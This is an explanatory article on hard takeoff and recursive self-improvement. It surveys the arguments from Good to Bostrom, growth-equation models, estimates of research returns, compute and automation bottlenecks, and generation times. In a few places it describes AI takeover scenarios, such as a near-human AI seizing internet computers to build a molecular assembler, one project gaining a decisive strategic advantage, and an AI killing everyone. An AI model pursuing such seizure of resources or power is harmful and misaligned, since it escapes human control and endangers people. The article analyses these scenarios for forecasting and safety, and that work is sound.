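# Hard takeoff: how fast AI could improve itself, and what technologies might follow

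## What is a hard takeoff?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days to months. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A soft takeoff reaches the same point over years or decades. The usual explanation for the speed of a hard takeoff is that building AI is itself intellectual work, so machines that do it well can build better machines, which then do it better still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term whether AI gives human engineers a little help or does the whole job, and whether the gains soon end or become runaway growth.

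### From Good to Yudkowsky

The core argument dates to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century.

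Good's date was wrong, and his premises don't fully support his conclusion because they don't establish how fast machines would improve. A machine that can design a better one may still take years to do it, or the tenth improvement may be far harder than the first.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, adding that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the "Post-Human era" to have begun "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it appeared. He argued by analogy with evolution, and admitted that he had only analogies to offer. Animals can adapt and invent, but not much faster than natural selection works. People can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds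 that ran such tests much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans left the other animals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, defined a hard takeoff in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) as a mind going from human-equivalent intelligence or less to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". In his essay *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he argued that this could happen because self-improvement can compound, like interest that an investor reinvests instead of spending. Until now, he wrote, human brains of roughly constant power have done the work of improving technology. Once AI can improve its own intelligence, he expected progress either to peter out quickly or to accelerate sharply and "go FOOM". A gradual climb would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

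One commenter under the essay objected that the growth rate in the compound-interest equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast from slow. Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint that the range of possible speeds is enormous and the human timescale is a tiny part of it. His reply is persuasive only if the speed of AI is a random draw, and another commenter pointed out that it isn't, because people do all the early work at human speed and an AI would depend on the human economy for its parts for some time afterwards. Yudkowsky himself doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff in numbers.

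### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), tried to put the question in a form that people could argue about piece by piece. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014) sets out his model, which begins with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so the higher it is, the less a given effort achieves. Bostrom thought that human organisations have high recalcitrance, since the world spends a vast amount of effort on them and becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. Computer hardware might have low recalcitrance, because a project with money can buy more of it. He found the recalcitrance of AI algorithms hard to judge, though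 it could be very low if everything else were ready and a single insight were missing.

If the effort put into improving an AI (optimization power) and the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance) both stay constant, its intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If the AI supplies the effort itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the optimization power, progress speeds up as long as the AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. Its intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and faster than exponentially if recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance climbs steeply because the easy ideas have run out, growth slows down.

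Bostrom used "crossover" for the point where the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. Grace used Google to show how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google makes web searching 10% faster and its employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which makes almost no difference. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts and drove their cars, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would begin to matter.

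Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He expected optimization power, the effort put into improving the AI, to rise, first because AI near the human level would attract money and talent, and then because the AI would help improve itself. He expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, to hold steady or fall. He therefore thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

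Grace broke this reasoning into ten steps and was not convinced. The equation is true by definition, and Bostrom gave intelligence no unit, so the argument depends entirely on the forecasts of effort and resistance. She thought the most disputable step was the claim that heavy investment before the crossover will either cause explosive growth by itself or bring the crossover close. Many projects attract heavy investment without ever producing most of their own inputs. A commenter on her guide questioned another of Bostrom's reasons, that a human-level AI could make a quick leap by reading the whole internet. The commenter asked why its builders would not already have trained it on the internet before it reached human level. Developers have since trained language models on much of the public web while those models were still well short of human ability, which supports the objection.

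### Speed, suddenness, spread and height

People who disagree about "fast" and "slow" takeoff often mean different quantities. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue posted on the forum LessWrong, lists more than ten usages. Most of the confusion comes from four questions.

One measure of a hard takeoff is how long it takes. A three-month takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's scheme but hard according to the LessWrong entry on the subject, which includes "minutes, days, or months." More recently, *My takeaways from AI 2027*, a 2025 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, described a one-year transition as a fast takeoff. In the sections below, "hard" means days to months, which overlaps Bostrom's fast class and the quicker part of his moderate one.

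A takeoff can be fast without being sudden if growth follows a curve that everyone expected. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, while a four-year doubling needs about 19% a year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic boom on record, and it would also serve as a warning. In his picture of a fast takeoff, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without an intermediate period at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected this measure in a debate with Christiano. He expected growth of about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, in which case economic statistics would give no warning. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* had described the opposite extreme, a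 soft takeoff so drawn out that people might still dispute when it began and ended.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether a single project would take off alone. Yudkowsky pictured one AI outgrowing everybody else, while Hanson expected improvements to spread between competitors, so that no project would get far ahead. Hanson still thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months. In their 2008 debate, which they later published as a book, he remarked that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local takeoff. Two years is far outside his 2001 definition of a hard takeoff, but one project could pull away from the world over two years as well as over two days.

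For that to happen, the project must do most of the relevant research itself. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, pointed out that if a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity adds just 0.5% to its overall progress. A group that created most of the progress it used might gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all others combined.

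The last dimension of a takeoff is height, or how capable the AI becomes. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates how much more capable than humans AI can become from how much time and money it takes to get there. Vinge had made a related distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach a single human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Bostrom set the end point of a takeoff very high, at a system whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of present-day humanity combined. The starting point is also unclear, since AI tends to surpass people in some fields long before others. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same growth in capability but report takeoffs of different lengths, because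 they choose different start and end points.

### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" now has two uses. In one, it means a great compression of time, with capability staying finite throughout. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses it this way, for a pace of change that would force the world to handle major challenges far faster than human institutions normally work.

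The other use comes from mathematical models in which capability reaches infinity by a definite date. Suppose an AI's capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, because every doubling takes the same amount of time. Mathematicians call the point where capability becomes infinite a singularity. Vinge used the word more broadly, to mean the point where existing models of the world stop working.

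Ord showed that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose capability doubled in twelve months, then in six, four, three and so on (a year divided by one, two, three, four). It would eventually overtake any exponential, but the doubling times would add up to an infinite total, so capability would still be finite at any given date. The standard equations leave out this case because any faster-than-exponential growth in them ends in a singularity. This makes it easy to confuse the two meanings of "explosion".

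Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes the curve would literally reach infinity. Modellers expect some limit to take over first, and they use the curve to describe growth before that point. One possible limit is the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from an AI to its improved successor. The curve can become vertical only if this time shrinks towards zero.

From here on, "intelligence explosion" has only the first meaning, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This need not amount to a hard takeoff. If AI did three years of research in six months and then stalled slightly above human level, that would be an intelligence explosion that didn't produce superintelligence. Many recent models of an intelligence explosion track efficiency, the amount of work an AI gets out of a given amount of computing, rather than intelligence. Ord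 calls this an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Better AI and new technology

Stories about hard takeoff usually treat two separate steps as one. In the first, AI improves AI. This might not require new equipment, because better AI can find better algorithms and training data, which make better AI on the same chips. This cycle is called the software feedback loop. Its main physical input is compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it and test research ideas.

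In the second step, the improved AI develops other technologies. A technology explosion is a burst of progress across science and engineering, set off by large numbers of AI systems doing research. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Some writers also expect molecular manufacturing, in which programmable machines a few billionths of a metre across build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely.

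In 2001, Yudkowsky treated an AI's gain in intelligence as separate from the technology it might then develop. He thought an AI beyond the human level could develop nanotechnology quickly, but also that its intelligence alone would be "enormous power with or without the trappings of material technology". Others have made new technology a step towards superintelligence. In a scenario that the Alignment Forum entry on the intelligence explosion presents as a common example, a near-human AI takes over computers on the internet, uses them to design a molecular assembler, turns a large section of bedrock into a supercomputer, and only then becomes superintelligent. If the assembler proves impossible, or takes ten years to build, that takeoff stops halfway, while a takeoff that ran on software alone would be unaffected.

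The first step can therefore happen without the second. A superintelligence might exist in a data centre while hospitals, power stations and factories remain as they were the month before. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose criticism Grace cites, argued that faster thinking cannot speed up progress much, because slower processes soon become the bottleneck, the step that limits overall speed. Kelly was criticising takeoff in general, but his argument applies more strongly to the second step, where cells have to grow and concrete has to set. The first step takes time too, because of training runs and experiments on chips. The second step could also happen without a completed first one, since millions of AI researchers no cleverer than good human scientists might transform technology.

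## When would AI research speed itself up?

In Bostrom's model, progress speeds up if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. Economists had an equation for how these two effects combine long before AI could do research, and most models of an intelligence explosion are now based on it.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Ord writes it as

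dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

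If β were zero, a fixed team of researchers would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, as Jones assumed, that percentage shrinks each year. The economy in Jones's model avoids this slowdown only because its growing population supplies more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Suppose it can do all the work of AI research. Then labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

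dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If compute stays fixed, this rate rises as the software improves when λ is larger than β. When the two are equal, the rate is constant, so growth is exponential. When β is larger, it falls as the software improves, even though AI is doing all the research.

Most writers express the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. They call r the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both versions of r are above 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 by the usual definition and 1.2 by Ord's.

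With those values, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the one before (2^−0.2). If the first takes four months, the tenth takes a little over one month, and all ten take about 23 months. By then the software is a thousand times as efficient as at the start. If λ is instead 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The tenth then takes 14 months, and all ten take nearly seven years.

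A value of r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates, and so how long a takeoff lasts, also depends on the individual values of λ and β. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take 30 months instead of 23.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could run about 20 million AI researchers on the chips it already has, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The paper divides the roughly ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) that the company can generate in a day by the half a million that a model typically produces on a research task that would take a person a working day. The estimate assumes AI that matches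 human experts and costs no more to run than current systems.

### Estimates of r

Decades of progress in AI software offer a way to estimate r. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have been just enough to offset the rising difficulty, and r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes this comparison for several areas of software, measuring effort by the number of human researchers in each field. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the computing needed to run the best algorithms at a given level of performance fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. r would be 1 if the number of researchers also doubled every 15 months, and higher if it grew more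 slowly. Eth and Davidson concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew, which would put r above 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a more formal statistical estimate in 2025 for three areas of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning), and only the one for language models is entirely above 1.

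*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists these figures alongside others, including Ege Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer chess and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's for computer vision. Tadepalli's own estimate measures efficiency mainly by the computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, which determines how many AI researchers can run on the same chips. That efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, so the estimate of r is barely above 1.

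| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

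Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would become if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right and nothing else slowed it down. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. After nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

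That calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. In Jones's equation, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 32 months if λ is 0.7. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people.

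### Why the data are weak

Nobody has a good measure of A. Existing estimates of r for AI are mostly based on the computing needed to train a model to a given standard. Reducing that amount lets a developer train a more capable model, but it doesn't directly increase the number of models that can run. To treat the two as equivalent, Chan and colleagues had to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable.

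*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how much algorithms have recently improved each year, ranging from threefold to tenfold. If research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, a threefold improvement implies an r of about 1.3 and a tenfold one implies about 2.7. Research effort is also hard to measure. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique from image recognition, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people who contributed to the progress. This undercount distorts r only if the number of people missed grew at a different rate from the number counted.

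Compute also grew enormously over the same years, so some of what looks like better software may have worked only because developers had more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If compute stopped growing, r could be lower than the historical record suggests. But r could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools for a finished model.

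The estimates also come from a small group of researchers. Eth and Davidson both helped write the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Whitfill helped write the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Agreement among the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups.

### Diminishing returns

One of the philosopher David Thorstad's arguments against an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. In fields from farming to computer chips, steady progress has needed more and more research effort. If AI research follows the same pattern, AI could contribute a lot to it without causing runaway growth.

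One reply is that the equation already includes this effect. β measures diminishing returns, and r is above 1 if AI labour grows fast enough to overcome them. The estimates above 1 therefore imply that AI research has got harder slowly enough for a workforce that grows along with the software to keep up.

But this reply depends on the next thousandfold improvement resembling the last one, and some of the easiest gains can't be repeated. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and discovering that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's own contributions to better algorithms may quickly run into diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

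A takeoff does not need r to stay above 1 forever. In the earlier example, λ was 0.6, β was 0.4 and the first doubling took four months. Suppose β jumps to 0.8 after five doublings, so that r falls from 1.5 to 0.75. Progress then starts to slow, but by that point it is twice as fast as at the beginning. Ten doublings take about 31 months, longer than the original 23 but shorter than the 40 they would take at a constant four months each. Thorstad's objection therefore rules out an intelligence explosion only if returns fall early, before the software has improved much.

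### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. The growth equation above leaves this out, because it includes compute only as the hardware that AI researchers run on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats scarce compute as one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. Beyond some point, extra AI researchers might achieve nothing without more chips to test their ideas on.

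Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rewrote the equation so that research effort depends on both labour and research compute. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for limited compute, and the condition for acceleration is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves, in which case a fixed team of humans would also produce accelerating growth. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

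To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at what AI companies buy. Chips have become much cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace people with chips should therefore shift heavily towards chips, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep its ratio of chips to people about the same. σ is the percentage change in that ratio for each 1% change in relative price. The researchers collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations.

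The first version of their model gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute easily replace each other. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the training runs of the best current models, rather than just raw compute. If a company has ten times the compute but its best models also take ten times the compute to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gave a σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour cannot replace experiments at all.

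The two versions give opposite answers because the price of raw compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. In both, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. If compute was getting cheaper, they were substituting it for labor. But if the price of each useful experiment was rising faster than wages, they were spending more on experiments because labor could not replace them.

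Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs under study. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. Whitfill and Wu also report that their results hold up qualitatively in every check, but in one check a different way of pricing compute lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical threshold of 1.

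An explosion is also harder in the case in between, where σ is exactly 1, because r times labour's share of research effort has to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's share is a third, r would have to be above 3, but Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is 1.89.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments need less computing power and could continue to do so. That helps if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed standard. It does not help in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where the same advances also improve full-size training runs and the experiments have to keep up. A better reply is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones, as they already do. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve predictions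 made this way. In Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to learn from experiments a thousandth of full size allows a thousand times as many useful experiments, but it does not change the conditions for acceleration unless that ability keeps improving.

Even if compute limits how much AI can speed up research, the limit might be high. The research note from Forethought works through a case in which σ is about 0.83, which makes compute a bottleneck. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would then speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. If β is 0.4 and efficiency doubles every four months today, progress would start at 30 times today's pace, slow with each discovery, and return to today's pace after about twelve doublings. That would take a little over a year and make the software nearly 5,000 times as efficient. This is a best case, since it assumes unlimited AI labour from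 the first day. In that case, a compute bottleneck could rule out self-sustaining acceleration and still allow several years of progress in about one year.

Scarce compute could also limit how much better algorithms help. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an algorithm is useful only up to the scale of the training run that uses it. If T is training compute and A is the level of the algorithms, capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Once A has caught up with T, better algorithms add nothing until someone builds more data centres. The real limit is milder, but they cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. A takeoff on fixed hardware would lose some of the help that rising compute has given to software so far.

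### Data

AI also learns from data, and the supply of human writing is limited. According to Chan and colleagues, the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People will also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

Developers have found a way around this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI can change a training program, run it and measure whether the result improved. Biological experiments give slower, noisier and more expensive feedback. Limited data is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that AI could improve at AI research than to doubt that it could improve at everything.

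Cunningham and colleagues build this difference into their model by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research for the loop to accelerate, so it could produce systems that are superb at optimising code and proving theorems, while their judgment in business or medicine improves far more slowly for lack of data. That would be an intelligence explosion in a few fields but would fall short of superintelligence. They add that a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

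### Tasks that resist automation

The argument so far depends on the assumptions that AI can do every part of AI research and that having more researchers can make up for their having less ability. Tadepalli objects to the second assumption. Under the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is implausible, it is also implausible that enough copies of a mediocre AI would do better research than he does.

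In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many interdependent tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which people must do. The people limit total research effort, even if AI labour on the other tasks is unlimited. At Tadepalli's central setting, total effort can rise to about six times what the people could manage alone if they must still do half of the tasks, and to about 370 times if they must do a tenth. These limits depend heavily on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If it cannot do so at all, the limits fall to two times and ten times.

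Acceleration would therefore end if the human share stopped shrinking, but AI never has to automate everything as long as that share keeps shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli derives two conditions that must both hold. First, AI must become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is the familiar requirement that r exceed 1. Second, the set of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough, because otherwise those tasks would hold up research however efficient AI became. New abilities without efficiency gains would not be enough either, because a fixed number of AI workers would be spread over more and more tasks.

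To estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli used tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a human would take to do it, and the length of task that AI can complete half of the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the remaining human work, so 100 hours of work would fall to 40 after one doubling and 16 after two. After removing the part of this trend that came from growing compute, Tadepalli put the return on automation at 3.45, well above the required 1, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

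Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from noisy historical data. A more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

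The optimistic figure for automation assumes that 96 test tasks represent all of AI research. It also assumes that tasks are hard for AI because they are long. Some short decisions, such as choosing which idea is worth a month of computing, may be hard to automate for other reasons. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the compute problem would remain even if the model's two conditions were met.

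Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to make progress come in bursts. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to zero, the whole process would still need half as much compute as before, so its efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part.

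## Could a takeoff last days, or only months or years?

A discovery in AI research speeds up further research only once someone has built it into a working system. A better method of pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) does nothing for AI researchers until a new model has finished training with it. The growth equation leaves out this delay and treats AI research as a smooth process in which every discovery immediately speeds up the next. In August 2026 Ord worked out how such delays change an intelligence explosion.

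### Improvement comes in rounds

Ord compares self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps, because it has to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone before the system can amplify it again. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is often too short to notice. In AI research, the length of a step is the generation time, which can be months or years.

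Ord found that capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if rounds of improvement shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and capability keeps growing without an upper bound. The size of each gain hardly matters. Adding the same small amount each round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough, but if every round takes six months, capability is still finite at any given date, even if each round multiplies it by a larger factor than the last.

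One of Ord's examples comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the first doubling of computer speed took two years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, computers would be infinitely fast after four years. That schedule would require the seventh doubling to take 11 days and the eleventh 17 hours, and nobody can design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in 17 hours.

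*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years, and every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. In its equations, the computer science community becomes infinitely large at a date that depends on spending. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, AI equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, this happens after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it happens after 11.11 years, and with a hundredth after 21.51. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but still thought it very likely that the community could grow a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case.

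Computer speed never becomes infinite if each round of improvement has a minimum length. Suppose no round in Ord's version can take less than three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, as before, but every later one also takes three months. Five years after the start, computers are 512 times as fast, and they then get 16 times faster each year.

Growth can be even faster than that if each round brings a bigger gain than the last. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed delay to the growth equation, so that AI labour depends on the software of some months earlier. With Chan and colleagues' central estimates, which put r at about 1.39, capability reaches infinity in about 17 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay it never reaches infinity, but in the long run its logarithm doubles every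 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times as efficient would be a million times as efficient about six months later. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) found the same limiting rate with a different model. Beyond a certain point, faster research speeds up the feedback only if the development cycle gets shorter.

Ord's theorem also puts no limit on how much a single round can achieve. A takeoff could consist of two or three very productive training runs and be over within a year, even if the runs never got shorter.

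### From human pace to machine pace

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a minimum, he expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. At first people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace. Finally AI approaches some ceiling and levels off.

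This assumes that each round improves AI by the same percentage. If each round instead added a fixed amount, progress during the machine-paced phase would follow a straight line.

How dramatic this would be depends on how much faster machines make progress than humans do. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. For a hard takeoff, AI would also have to reach superintelligence before its progress levelled off.

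Observers could not tell from growth figures alone how the process would end, since even faster-than-exponential growth need not lead to infinity. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

### How long one round takes

AI can improve AI in several ways, some much slower than others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes a software loop, a chip-technology loop (AI designs better chips), and a chip-production loop (AI and robots make more chips). The first three rows of this table belong to the software loop.

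| What AI improves | Time for one round | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | seconds to hours | testing the new version |
| Post-training | days to months | further training and testing |
| Pretraining | about three months | training a new model from scratch |
| Chip technology | many months | refitting factories and making the new chips |
| Chip production | years | building new factories |

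Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. An AI could rewrite its own scaffolding hundreds of times a day, but Ord doubts that this would improve it much if the model stayed the same. Post-training changes the model itself by training it further on particular skills after pretraining. At the slow extreme, a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to develop.

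The software loop is the fastest but the least certain to make AI progress accelerate. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone, if regulation and other human obstacles don't interfere. The estimate for chip technology reflects past progress, in which each doubling of research on computer hardware has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. But each chip loop takes many months to complete, so neither could drive a takeoff of days or contribute much to one of months. A hard takeoff therefore has to depend mainly on software, at least at the start.

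### Getting around long training runs

Three months of pretraining per round looks like a serious obstacle to a quick software takeoff. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates how much it would slow a takeoff. When developers double the efficiency of training, they normally use the gain to get a smarter model from the same amount of compute. They could instead train an equally smart model with half the compute, in half the time.

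Davidson's rough central estimate is that AI software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If developers use a sixth doubling to halve training time, research and training both become twice as fast. Retraining then makes the acceleration take about 20% longer but doesn't stop it.

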